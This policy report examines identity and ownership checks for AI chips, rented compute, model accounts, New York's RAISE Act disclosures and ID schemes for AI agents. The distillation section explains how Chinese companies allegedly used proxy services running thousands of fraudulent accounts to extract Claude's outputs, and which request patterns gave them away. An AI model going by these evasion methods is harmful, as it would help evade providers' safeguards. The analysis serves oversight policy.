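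Old chips are another gap, since manufacturers may be unable to add a secure check to hardware they have already sold. Foreign customers also may not want chips that report to an American server, and could buy from Chinese makers instead. That objection would be weaker if the check returned only a distance, which reveals less than a report of what the chip is doing.

The method is also too imprecise for licensed sales within China. If Commerce allows one Beijing company to buy H200s and forbids another across the city, the timing of a signal cannot show which of them has the chips, because an error of one millisecond corresponds to 100 km of fibre. Officials would have to visit the buildings or go back to checking who controls the buyer.

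Physical smuggling remains common enough to justify a better location check. Jensen Huang acknowledged it in testimony to the Senate in early December, according to Euronews' *Are Nvidia's AI chips reaching China despite US export bans, and how?* (2026). A year earlier, The Information had reported that the Chinese developer DeepSeek was using thousands of chips that people had dismantled abroad and carried into China. Nvidia replied that it had seen no evidence of this and that the claim "seems far-fetched". A working location check could settle such disputes, at least for connected chips.

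A location check could not detect a chip that stays where it should but is used by someone else. The investor Stephen Wu, quoted by China Money Network, gave the example of Nvidia chips in Johor that comply fully with the rules "while a customer in Shenzhen logs in". Michael Kratsios, a White House adviser, said in the summer of 2026 that the Chinese AI company Moonshot had gained access to high-end Nvidia chips in Thailand. If Moonshot used them remotely, a location check would have correctly placed every chip in Thailand.

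## Renting compute and opening model accounts under another name

A company in Shenzhen can train its own model on chips rented by the hour in a Malaysian data centre, or pay to use a model that another company has trained. Either way, it doesn't need to smuggle chips and only has to hide its identity.

Renting gives the seller much more to go on than a sale does, because the seller deals with the customer every day.

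| What the seller can observe | Selling chips | Renting out compute | Selling access to a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Once, at the sale | With every bill | With every bill |
| Where the customer is | The delivery address | Where each login appears to come from | Where each login appears to come from |
| How much they use | The number of chips | The hours of use for each type of chip | The number and length of requests |
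| What they use it for | What the buyer says | What the customer says, plus hints from how the chips are connected | The requests themselves |
| Whether the seller can cut them off | Rarely | At any time | At any time |

A login's apparent location is weak evidence of where the customer is, because customers can route their traffic through another country. The model company sees the most, since its software answers each request, but it may have promised business customers not to read their requests.

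### Egan and Heim's plan for large compute customers

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) explains how banks' duty to know their customers could apply to companies that rent out chips, an idea similar to one Microsoft had already suggested. At the time, American cloud companies did not have to verify a customer's identity before renting out advanced AI chips.

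The checks would apply once a customer's project reached a set number of calculations. Egan and Heim suggested starting at the level needed to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, two of the most powerful models of 2023. GPT-4 cost an estimated $50 million to train, so the rule would have affected only a handful of customers, all of whom could afford the paperwork. A provider can estimate the number of calculations from its bills:

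*C* = *n* × *t* × *p* × *u*

The total number of calculations a customer runs is the number of chips multiplied by the rental time in seconds, each chip's top speed in calculations per second, and the fraction of that speed the customer achieves. A customer who rents 10,000 chips for 90 days, each with a top speed of 10¹⁵, and achieves 40% of that speed runs about 3 × 10²⁵ calculations. Outsiders estimate that training GPT-4 took roughly 2 × 10²⁵. The provider knows everything except the fraction achieved, and can assume 100% to be safe, which gives about 8 × 10²⁵.

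Warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold would give the provider time to check a customer whose compute use is growing. Egan and Heim expected few borderline cases, because most customers use either far less compute than a frontier developer or about as much. The threshold would need regular review, because they reported that training compute was doubling every six to 12 months. At that pace, a threshold set at the 2023 frontier would by 2026 apply to projects 8 to 64 times smaller than the largest.

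A customer above the threshold would have to supply proof of incorporation, a registered address, a tax number and a list of directors. It would also have to give each beneficial owner's name, date of birth, nationality, home address and official identity number. The provider would check these against government registers, ask what the compute was for and, where relevant, find out who was subletting it. The subletting question matters most for a company like Megaspeed, whose own customers were the ones US officials worried about.

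Providers would report customers that matched a "high-risk" profile set by the government. Warning signs could include an Entity List designation, directors with strong ties to a country of concern, unclear sources of funding, or a request for far more compute than leading models normally need. Providers would also keep records of the customers they refused, which could help investigators trace someone who had tried several providers.

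### Split projects and missing owners

Egan and Heim expected customers to try to stay under the threshold by splitting a large project into small ones. Bank customers did the same when American banks had to report transactions above $10,000. Splitting is harder in AI, because developers prefer to train on one large group of chips with fast connections between them. Providers could also compare their customers using private set intersection, which Egan and Heim mention. It lets two companies find the names on both their lists without revealing the rest. But it would miss Marta Kovac if she rented from each provider through a different shell company.

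The plan relied partly on the American ownership register, which was due to open in January 2024, to deal with shell companies. The Treasury has since exempted every company formed in the United States. A provider can still ask an American equivalent of Alder Ltd who owns it, but has no federal register to check the answer against.

They also suggest that government investigators make spot checks, which would not depend on a register. This is feasible because so few customers rent compute on this scale. A small team could visit a few dozen AI developers and ask who controls them, though nobody could investigate five million British companies this way.

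Someone would also have to check that providers comply. Egan and Heim recount that American regulators did not enforce banks' reporting duty from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985, and customers became more evasive. This suggests that sellers respond more to penalties than to reminders of the law, though a single case cannot show how large the effect would be for cloud companies.

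### The January 2024 proposal and the Remote Access Security Act

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed identity checks for all foreign customers of American cloud companies, however little they rented. The proposal rested partly on an order President Trump signed in January 2021 to stop foreign hackers from using American servers anonymously. Providers and their foreign resellers would have had to record each customer's name, address, source of payment, email, telephone number and internet addresses. Business customers would also have had to name their beneficial owners, under the same two tests as the Corporate Transparency Act. Providers would have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

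The proposal did not cover American customers with only American owners. If Paul Reyes were a US citizen, Marta could have had him form an American company and claim to own it. The provider would have had to identify the real owner to learn that the rule applied.

The Commerce Department took comments until the end of April 2024 and appears never to have issued a final rule. In January 2025 Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which had called for the reports on model training, but left his own 2021 order in place. In mid-2026 Congress was still discussing a much weaker measure, the Cloud Security Act, introduced in June 2026. IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026) reports that the bill would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the department.

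In a 2009 opinion that it reaffirmed in 2014, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said that its export rules did not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore rent chips that it was not allowed to buy.

The *Remote Access Security Act* would let the Commerce Department control a foreign person's use of American technology over a network if that use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden introduced a Senate version in December 2025 (Senator Dave McCormick's office, *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act*, 2025). The House passed its bill on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22 (The Lobby, *Remote Access Security Act*). That bill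 went to the Senate Banking Committee and seems to have stalled there. In mid-November 2026, Tang's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* reported only that it had passed the House.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

The administration acted without waiting for the Senate. Tang reports that Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive the week before, after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who used to lead Megaspeed. The administration's rule of 19 November, which makes exporters investigate their customers' owners, also requires a licence to export advanced chips if the exporter knows that a data centre will use them to provide a "significant" amount of compute to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another embargoed country.

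"Significant" means a total processing performance above 12 million, a score that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it works on. An Nvidia H100 or H200 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 of those chips. Running at 40% of their top speed, 760 H100s would take about two years to train a model the size of GPT-4. A Chinese company can therefore rent enough chips to run a model or train a small one without triggering this rule, but not enough to train a leading model quickly.

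Morrison Foerster explains that data centres count as one if they are networked to share work. This makes it harder for one operator to stay below the limit by spreading a customer's work over several buildings. Unconnected operators would still need to know about each other's customers to detect a customer who splits work between them. Egan and Heim's proposal that providers share lists has not been put into practice.

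The rule also covers a data centre that takes on a Chinese customer later. The Bureau of Industry and Security says data centres that already served such customers above the limit must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". Public comments close on 19 January, so the limit and other details could still change.

The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that suggests products or videos, because it poses less of a security risk. This exemption will be difficult to police because a data centre has to know what its customer is doing. Egan and Heim found that providers often cannot verify this, and some sell "confidential" computing that makes it technically impossible for them to see a customer's data. The type of chips and how they are connected can show that a customer's stated use is implausible, but a large recommender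 and a language model may run on similar equipment.

The rule applies to chip exports, so it concerns data centres abroad. The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department regulate remote use, which could also cover a foreign customer of a data centre in Virginia. Companies in China that buy chips lawfully now have a KYC duty too. Licence conditions published in January (Federal Register, 2026) require the buyer to screen its customers and stop unauthorised people from using the chips remotely. The US government must then rely on a company in China to turn customers away, and has little chance to inspect its records.

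### Identity rules set by OpenAI and Anthropic

AI companies set their own rules for customers who want a finished model. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, does not sell access to them in China, citing "legal, regulatory, and security risks" (The Hacker News, 2026). In September 2025 it extended the ban to companies controlled from China and other unsupported regions, wherever they operate. The ban covers any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in those regions.

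Anthropic's ownership test resembles the American government's 50% affiliates rule for chip buyers, but differs slightly at the threshold. A joint venture that is exactly half Chinese-owned would pass it, though it could still fail Anthropic's broader test of control. Aivres would fail the ownership test if Inspur held most of its shares. Alder Ltd would pass with Paul as its shareholder, even if he forwarded every answer to Marta's office in Shenzhen. Anthropic also has less power than a government to demand a shareholder list.

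In April 2025, OpenAI introduced verification for organisations that wanted to use certain advanced models in their own software. Someone from the organisation shows an identity document from a supported country, and each document can verify only one organisation every 90 days. Companies House has no such limit, so one person can front 30 British companies at once but can verify only four or five OpenAI organisations a year with one document.

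In February 2026 OpenAI added Trusted Access for Cyber, a scheme that gives verified people and approved businesses easier access to its models' cybersecurity abilities. Identity is useful here because a request to find a flaw in a program looks much the same whether it comes from the program's owner or a thief. A verified name lets OpenAI hold someone responsible afterwards, and a record of work in security is harder to borrow than a passport. But a verified researcher acting in good faith can still pass an answer to someone who misuses it.

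### The 24,000 accounts that Anthropic described

The largest known breach of such rules became public on 23 February 2026, when Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic says their aim was distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. Companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones, but Anthropic's terms forbid competitors from distilling Claude.

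| Company | Exchanges | What it sought | How Anthropic says it identified the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Step-by-step reasoning, grading of answers, and replies to political questions that would satisfy censors | Details attached to requests led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, and the use of tools and computers | Details attached to requests matched the public profiles of senior staff |
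| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and the use of tools | Technical traces, and timing that matched its published product plans |

The companies reached Claude through proxy services, which resell access to models that their customers cannot buy directly. One service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at the same time and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it. The proxy is a front company, like those used to buy chips, and it can serve many hidden customers at once.

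The 16.5 million exchanges average about 690 per account, which a busy programmer might reach within weeks, so most of the accounts may have looked ordinary on their own. Anthropic noticed the campaigns because large numbers of accounts sent near-identical requests about the same narrow skills. The accounts in DeepSeek's campaign also shared payment methods and were active in synchronised patterns. Global Witness found suspicious British companies similarly, through addresses and officers that many of them shared.

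The MiniMax campaign was still running when Anthropic found it. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. An ordinary customer might switch just as quickly, but thousands of unrelated accounts would be unlikely to switch together.

Anthropic's count of the accounts and exchanges is more credible than its claim that three named competitors were behind them, because it could count them directly but the link takes more inference. Anthropic says it made the link with "high confidence" and, in some cases, with support from other companies, but it has described the evidence without publishing the underlying records. It also supports export controls and argues that the campaigns strengthen the case for them, so it has a commercial and a political interest in the story. Fortune (2026) treats the claims as allegations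 and asks where the line lies between wrongdoing and standard industry practice. None of the three companies had replied publicly when TechInformed published its report, but their silence is not an admission, especially since they could face American sanctions.

Anthropic has since tightened its checks on accounts for universities, security researchers and start-ups, the routes that fraudsters used most. It also shares technical warning signs with other developers and cloud companies. If this sharing works, a customer banned by one provider will find it harder to open an account with another, unlike the researchers, who could email another seller of companies after one refused.

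### Lent identities and the cost of an account

Anthropic does not say whether the 24,000 accounts used invented, stolen or borrowed names. A passport check would stop most invented names but be less effective against borrowed ones, as employers have learned from North Korean workers who take remote jobs under American identities.

In November 2025 the Justice Department announced that three American men had pleaded guilty to lending their identities to such workers. The men kept the employers' laptops at home so that the workers appeared to log in from the United States, and two of them took drug tests in the workers' place. One of the three, a soldier at the time, earned at least $51,000, and the others earned less than $5,000 each. The employers had checked genuine documents, and even the drug tests did not reveal who was doing the job.

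Checks can still make a network of accounts expensive. Suppose someone needs *N* exchanges, can make *q* per account before attracting attention, and must pay *c* for each borrowed identity. The identities then cost *N*/*q* × *c*. The table uses 16.5 million exchanges and £450 per identity, the price Donna offered on Facebook for a stand-in company director.

| Exchanges per account | Accounts needed | Cost of identities |
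|---|---|---|
| 690 | about 24,000 | £10.8 million |
| 5,000 | 3,300 | £1.5 million |
| 50,000 | 330 | £150,000 |

Lending a name for an online account carries fewer duties than becoming a director, so the real price may be lower. Even £10.8 million is modest compared with the cost of training a leading model. But finding 24,000 willing people is a large operation, and any of them might talk. An evader can save money by using fewer accounts more heavily, but this makes each one easier to notice. Identity checks and monitoring therefore work better together. A company needs monitoring to notice a single account doing the work of a hundred, but without identity checks, an evader can spread the work over thousands of free accounts instead.

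### Open-weight models as an alternative

Someone who fails an identity check may not need the account. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the trained model, so anyone can download it and run it on their own or rented chips. No one has to know who the user is, and the developer cannot cut them off. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka estimated on 3 December 2026 that, judging by benchmark scores, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best publicly available closed ones.

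If that is right, account checks can keep most abilities from a determined person for about three months. This is a serious objection to checking every customer of an ordinary model, because a fraudster who wants convincing emails can use an open model that is a few months behind. The objection is weaker for the newest and most dangerous abilities. Three months may be long enough for a software company to find and repair flaws before attackers have a model that can find them. A competitor that wants to copy the latest closed model also gains little from an open one that is already behind it.

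The gap may depend partly on how well account checks work. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Raschka ranks as the leading open-weight model, comes from Moonshot, one of the companies that Anthropic accused. If Moonshot learned much from Claude's answers, better checks might have left its models further behind. Anthropic suggests that a significant part of Chinese developers' progress comes from such copying. But 3.4 million exchanges are a tiny part of what a modern model learns from, and nobody outside Moonshot can say how much they helped.

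Someone who downloads a model still needs chips to run it. One person can rent a small amount of compute, far below any threshold in this section, but a company that wants to serve millions of people or train a successor model needs a large data centre. Checks on compute therefore keep some of their value even when models can be downloaded freely. Egan and Heim concede that their scheme would miss small, specialised models that could help with biological or chemical weapons, and would leave those to other safeguards.

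### The burden on honest customers

These rules mostly inconvenience people who have done nothing wrong. If a model company had 10 million accounts and 24,000 were fraudulent, it would have to check more than 400 honest customers for each fraudulent one. Each check requires a document that some people lack and others, such as journalists working on sensitive stories, reasonably prefer not to hand over.

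Ownership bans affect people regardless of what they do. The Chinese group Geely owns most of Volvo Cars, so on a literal reading of Anthropic's rule, a Swedish engineer at Volvo cannot use Claude at work. Anthropic reasons that a parent company can order a subsidiary to hand over what it has, and an American supplier would probably never find out. Some subsidiaries do pose that risk, but the rule treats an established carmaker like Volvo the same as a new front company.

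Checks on compute can be much less intrusive if they apply only to the largest customers. A company that spends tens of millions of dollars usually negotiates with a sales team and has already given its bank most of the same information. The provider can measure the size of a project from the customer's bills, without reading its code or data. Egan and Heim would combine a light identity check for all cloud customers with full checks near the frontier. Extending the full checks to everyone could be expensive, as it has been for banks. By an estimate that Egan and Heim cite, American financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on preventing financial crime in 2022.

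## New York's ownership disclosure for AI developers

Anthropic checks who owns its customers, and from 1 January 2027 New York will require the largest AI developers to disclose their own owners. The state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is mainly a safety law. It requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents within 72 hours. Section 1428 adds the ownership disclosure. Governor Hochul signed the Act on 19 December 2025, the same day she vetoed the bill to widen New York's LLC register. She signed a revised version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

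### What a developer must file

Section 1428 (New York State Senate, *Large frontier developer disclosure*, 2026) bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement. The statement must list the developer's trading names, main address, New York offices, three contacts and owners. Private companies must disclose much more about their owners than publicly traded ones.

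| | Private company | Publicly traded company |
|---|---|---|
| Current owners | Everyone with 5% or more | Everyone with 50% or more |
| Former owners | Everyone who had 5% or more in the past five years | None |
| Renewal | Every two years, or sooner if the reported information changes materially or the model changes hands | The same |

The 5% threshold is much stricter than the 25% used in Britain and the EU, and it matches what Advani and colleagues recommended for foreign companies that own UK property.

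The five-year list makes a last-minute transfer less useful for hiding an owner. If Marta Kovac sold a 30% stake in a private AI developer to Paul Reyes in December 2026, the developer would still have to name her as a former owner in January. The list wouldn't help if Paul had held the shares on her behalf from the beginning. She would be a current beneficial owner, and her name would appear only if the developer knew about her and reported it.

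Britain asks foreign property owners for an annual update. New York instead requires AI developers to file a new statement after any material change, but sets no deadline in days. A secret agreement that gives someone control over an owner's votes might not count as a material change, because the names and percentages in the statement would stay the same.

### Terms the Act leaves undefined

The Act defines 16 terms, but not "beneficially own" or "interest", so a 5% interest could mean 5% of the shares by value, 5% of the votes or 5% of the profits. In ordinary legal usage a nominee is not a beneficial owner, so a truthful statement should name Marta instead of Paul. But section 1428 has no separate test for someone who controls a company without owning part of it, whereas British law counts anyone who can appoint most of the board.

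The Act does use control to decide whether a developer is large enough to be covered. The developer has to add the revenue of every company that controls it, that it controls, or that is under common control with it. It therefore has to establish who controls it, but section 1428 doesn't require it to report this.

A developer could apparently also list a company as an owner and leave out whoever owns that company, because Section 1428 requires a list of "persons or entities". The same gap hid the people behind many foreign-owned properties in Britain.

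The Act deals better with split stakes. Its definition of a person includes a "group of persons acting in concert", so ten associates who each hold 4% and agree to vote together would count as one person with 40%. Officials would still have to find out about the agreement.

It is also unclear which rule covers a private developer with a publicly traded parent, because the rules for private and public companies both seem to apply. If the parent owns 80% of the developer and a private investor owns 20%, the developer would have to disclose the investor under the 5% rule but not under the 50% rule.

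The state could settle most of these questions without a new law. Its oversight office, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), decides what information the statement must contain and can issue regulations. DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) notes that the portal is behind a login and cites official guidance called "Information for Frontier Developers", but mentions no regulation that defines a beneficial owner. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) doesn't mention one either.

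### Checking the statements and seeing the owners

The Act does not require an identity check or a control check. DIGIT must review the incident reports that developers send it, but it need not review their ownership statements. The Act also doesn't require shareholders to tell the developer whom they are acting for, so a developer could unknowingly file a false list.

DIGIT is also new. It got its first full-time employee in September, as Spangler reported in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026). The attorney general announced a separate AI enforcement unit on 17 November and was still hiring for it.

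A small staff matters less at DIGIT than it did at Companies House, which had millions of companies to police. The state has not said who has registered. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) expects OpenAI and Anthropic to register, and the thresholds are so high that there may be a couple of dozen registrants at most. A few analysts could read every registrant's shareholder agreements and interview its directors. Large developers must also share DIGIT's running costs, so it does not have to compete with schools and hospitals for money.

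DIGIT will publish a list of the developers that have filed, but the Act does not require it to name their owners. The Act does require the list to leave out contact details, which suggests that lawmakers thought DIGIT might publish other parts of the statements.

A journalist could also request an ownership statement under New York's freedom of information law. The RAISE Act exempts incident reports and assessments of the risks from a developer's internal use of its models from that law, but not ownership statements. DIGIT might still withhold some details under the general exemptions for personal privacy and business secrets.

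Access to the full data matters less in New York than it did in Britain, because a couple of dozen statements are unlikely to contain the kind of patterns that Global Witness found among millions of companies. But a former employee or rival investor who saw one developer's list might notice a missing name.

### Which developers have to file

A developer has to file if it passes two tests and its model has a connection to New York:

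- It has used, or intends to use, more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model.
- Together with its affiliates, it had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.
- Someone develops, deploys or operates the model at least partly in New York.

About 32,000 chips, each running at 40% of a top speed of 10¹⁵ calculations per second, would perform 10²⁶ calculations in 90 days. The 10²⁶ total includes later training, such as fine-tuning. Unlike New York's LLC law, the Act contains its own definitions, so a federal agency can't narrow it by accident.

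The revenue test leaves the largest gap. A new laboratory could raise billions of dollars from investors unknown to the public, train a frontier model and sell nothing. It would have to report safety incidents but not its owners. If its revenue first passed $500 million in 2028, it would have to file from January 2029. The five-year list would then include any early backers who had held at least 5%, but the laboratory would already have operated for years without naming them.

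A developer can't avoid the revenue test by moving its sales to a sister company, because affiliates' revenue counts too. An investor's revenue counts only if the investor controls the developer or is under common control with it. The revenue of a large technology company with a 30% stake but no control would therefore not push a small laboratory over the threshold.

Companies that adapt other people's models may also fall outside the disclosure rule. Whether a company is a frontier developer depends on how much computing power it has itself used or intends to use. A company that downloads an open-weight model and uses a hundredth of the threshold amount to improve it would probably not qualify, however much it earns. Two companies that each did half of the training might also stay below the threshold, unless they were acting in concert and so counted as one person.

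Leaving New York is harder for a company that sells to the public, because it would have to turn away customers in the state as well as close its offices there. The Act would not cover a company that trained a model in Texas and used it only in its own laboratory there. The Act also exempts Empire AI, a state-backed research consortium, and academic research at New York's accredited universities.

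### The penalties in proportion

DIGIT can fine a developer $1,000 for each day it fails to file or to correct false information. That comes to $365,000 a year, which is 0.073% of annual revenue for a developer that has just passed $500 million and less than 0.004% for one with $10 billion. New York's LLC law allows fines of up to $500 a day for companies that may have no revenue.

A larger penalty may be available. If a large developer fails to publish or transmit a "compliant document" that the Act requires, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Filing an incomplete ownership statement arguably counts as such a failure, though a court would have to decide. The first penalty would be at most 0.2% of $500 million. The Act's rule against misleading statements would not apply, because it covers only statements about catastrophic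 risk and the developer's safety plan.

The daily fine has one advantage over British law, which is that DIGIT apparently wouldn't have to prove the developer knew its statement was false. That requirement made prosecutions for false filings difficult in Britain. But the Act would fine only the developer, not the hidden investor or the nominee. Someone who knowingly signed a false statement might also face prosecution under New York's general law against filing false documents.

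The ban on operating without a statement is weaker than it sounds, because nobody in New York can block an unregistered developer as the Land Registry blocks unregistered foreign buyers in Britain. A model would keep running unless the state took its developer to court. If a well-known developer failed to file, its absence from the published list might worry its customers more than a fine of $1,000 a day would, but a developer that filed a false statement would appear on the list like any other.

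### Anthropic before and after a stock market listing

Anthropic filed to go public on 26 October 2026. Its share structure is a useful test of section 1428 because it separates voting rights from financial interest. This analysis of the law does not allege wrongdoing by Anthropic, which disclosed the structure itself.

Fortune described the filing that month in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...*. Anthropic's seven co-founders hold, through a company, a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything except the choice of most directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly own Anthropic stock, elects a majority of the board. The founders can give away most of their equity without losing the 50.1%.

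The table shows who would have to appear in a statement, depending on what "interest" means. The 8% investor is hypothetical, and the table assumes that all other shares have equal votes.

| Holder | Private, counting equity | Private, counting votes | Listed, counting equity | Listed, counting votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' company, through its single share | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Trust that elects most directors | No | Unclear | No | Unclear |
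| Investor with 8% of the equity | Yes | No | No | No |

The investor is missing from the third column because the founders' share leaves only 49.9% of the votes for everyone else. An investor with 8% of the equity would have 0.08 × 49.9%, or about 4% of the votes. Counting only votes would therefore miss some large investors, and counting only equity could miss the founders' control. DIGIT could avoid both problems by requiring a developer to list anyone who passes either test.

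Even if votes count, the statement might name the founders' company and none of the founders. If each founder owned a seventh of that company, multiplying the stakes would give each about 7.2% of Anthropic's votes. That is enough to be named in the statement while Anthropic is private, but not once it is publicly traded. If DIGIT treated the seven founders as a group acting in concert, they would count as one person with 50.1% of the votes, whether Anthropic was private or publicly traded.

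The founders' company exceeds the 50% threshold for listed companies by only a tenth of a percentage point. If it held 49.9% of the votes, it would not have to be disclosed after a listing, but it would still usually win shareholder votes. For example, if 90% of the other votes were cast, it would have 49.9 out of about 95 votes, or 52.5%.

The trust is the most serious omission. Its power to appoint most of Anthropic's board would count as control in Britain, but may not count as an "interest" in New York. Someone who read only the ownership statement might never learn that the trust chose most of the directors.

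If Anthropic listed its shares, the public could still learn who its large investors were, because American securities law generally requires holders of more than 5% of a listed company's voting shares to report their stakes publicly. That may be why New York set its own threshold as high as 50%. But the RAISE Act applies that threshold to any "publicly traded" company, wherever its shares trade. British law is stricter, because it excuses a listed company from naming its owners only if its shares are on an approved exchange.

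### California, Illinois and the European Union

New York modelled much of the RAISE Act on California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026. The two laws require identical safety plans and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Those reports must give the developer's website and a way to contact the developer, but they don't have to name its owners. California has no equivalent of section 1428.

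Illinois's SB 315 takes effect in 2027 and will require large developers to have annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's July 2026 note, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. An auditor would see far more of a company than an official who receives a form, but an audit of safety practices need not examine who the shareholders are or whose instructions they follow.

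The EU's AI Act covers more models than New York's law. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of New York's threshold, and requires the developer to notify the European Commission. Developers outside the EU generally have to appoint a representative inside it, who keeps documents and answers to regulators. These rules let the authorities identify the company responsible for a model and reach someone about it, but they don't require a list of shareholders. Separate company rules require developers formed in the EU to name their beneficial owners.

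### Whether large developers are too visible to hide

Section 1428 arguably covers the wrong companies, because hidden owners seem more likely at the small or new ones it leaves out. A company with $500 million in revenue and tens of thousands of chips has auditors, banks, major investors and hundreds of employees, and reporters follow its funding rounds, so nobody would believe that Paul Reyes had founded it with his savings.

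That argument is good for founders but weaker for investors. A wealthy individual or a foreign government can invest through a fund, and outsiders may learn only the fund's name. An investor can also get a veto over important decisions through a private contract, without owning 5% of the developer. People asked who controlled Megaspeed because it was so large, but they could not learn the answer from its size.

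Section 1428 is therefore more likely to reveal a significant investor in a famous company than to identify a secret owner. Even revealing the investor depends on how DIGIT designs the form. If DIGIT required developers to trace each fund to the people who control it, and to name anyone who can appoint most of the board or veto its decisions, the statement would cover both the hidden investor and Anthropic's trust.

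## Identity schemes for deployed AI agents

New York's ownership statements may show who owns the company that trained an AI model. They won't help a business that receives an order from an agent built on that model, because the business needs to know who sent the agent.

Suppose Marta Kovac wants to rent a server without giving her name. She instructs an AI agent through an account that belongs to Alder Ltd, a company that names Paul Reyes as its owner. The agent starts a sub-agent, which compares prices and orders a server from a hosting company. The hosting company could ask four questions about its new customer.

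| Question | Answer here | Use of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which model is it? | A commercial model with millions of users | Judging its abilities and known faults |
| Which running copy is it? | One sub-agent, started this morning | Finding its logs, blocking it |
| Which operator runs it? | The AI company, for Alder's account | Getting someone to stop it and hand over records |
| On whose authority does it act? | Marta's | Finding the person who should answer for the order |

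Only the last two answers lead to someone who can be held responsible for the order. The model's name leads to its developer, who may be responsible for a defect but did not order the server. A running copy has no money or address, and it may be gone within hours. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) discusses a case in which Air Canada argued it was not liable for what its chatbot had told a customer. The judge disagreed because the chatbot was part of the airline's own digital infrastructure.

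An identity scheme can record an agent's operator without establishing whose instructions the agent follows. *AICID* (2026) describes a prototype register of AI systems that contribute to scientific papers. Each record names the base model, its version and a linked human operator. The minimum record has no field for evidence that this person directs the system, so it could name the wrong person as easily as a company register can.

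### An ID for each running copy

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposed an early scheme for telling apart running copies of an AI system, which it calls instances. An instance is roughly one chat session. The deployer, the company that runs the system for its users, gives each instance an identifier with one part for the system and one for the instance. The deployer also attaches or links to other information, such as the system's documentation, past incidents, and the IDs of any instances that started this one or were started by it. The agent sends the ID with every request it makes.

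A hosting company that receives an ID has to establish four things:

- nobody altered the ID on the way;
- the ID comes from the deployer it names;
- it belongs to the agent that presented it;
- the deployer is trustworthy.

Encrypted connections and digital signatures can largely deal with the first three. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. Chan and colleagues leave the fourth aside.

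One example is an agent that malfunctions and starts spamming discussion forums. Each forum can block the agent's ID and report it to the deployer, which can shut the agent down everywhere. Without a shared ID, a forum could block the agent from its own site, but the agent could keep spamming other forums.

In another example, a user's agent makes scam calls through sub-agents, which may run on several companies' systems. The telephone company records each sub-agent's ID. The police follow the links back to the first agent and then, perhaps with a warrant, obtain the user's details from the deployer. Chan and colleagues admit that the police might identify the user without IDs by tracing internet addresses, but that this could take longer.

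The links are easy to avoid. If Marta copies her first agent's instructions into a new session by hand, the deployer has no reason to connect the two. She could also run an open-weight model herself, and then there would be no deployer to issue an ID. A hosting company could refuse agents without IDs, but Chan and colleagues recommend still letting them in, perhaps with a limit on their requests. The researchers would attach a user's identity to an ID only where the stakes are high. In most cases, then, the ID would lead the hosting company to the AI company, which would have to look up the account.

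### Signed permission from a user

South and colleagues concentrate on authority. Their design extends OpenID Connect, a standard that lets people use an account with a provider such as Google to log in to other websites. If Paul authorised Alder's agent this way, the process would have four steps:

1. Paul logs in to the provider, which issues a signed token with information about him.
2. He registers the agent, which gets a token of its own. This can describe the agent's abilities and limitations.
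3. He signs a delegation token that refers to the other two and sets out what the agent may do.
4. The hosting company checks the tokens before it accepts the order.

The delegation token should have an expiry date or point to a place where a service can check whether the user has withdrawn it. Withdrawal stops the agent only at services that check. It also leaves Paul's login intact, so he could authorise a replacement within minutes.

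A sub-agent needs a way to inherit the limits of the agent that delegates to it. South and colleagues describe a project management agent that asks an accounting agent for financial data. The accounting agent replies with a precise interpretation of its permission, such as read-only access to two columns of a table. The user or the project management agent then approves this interpretation and keeps a record. Users who have to approve too many such requests may start agreeing without reading them.

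The scheme is only as reliable as the login behind it. South and colleagues would allow a link to a robust digital identity or to an ordinary email account, which Marta could open in any name. Even if Paul used his passport, his signature would prove that he had authorised the agent but not who had told him to.

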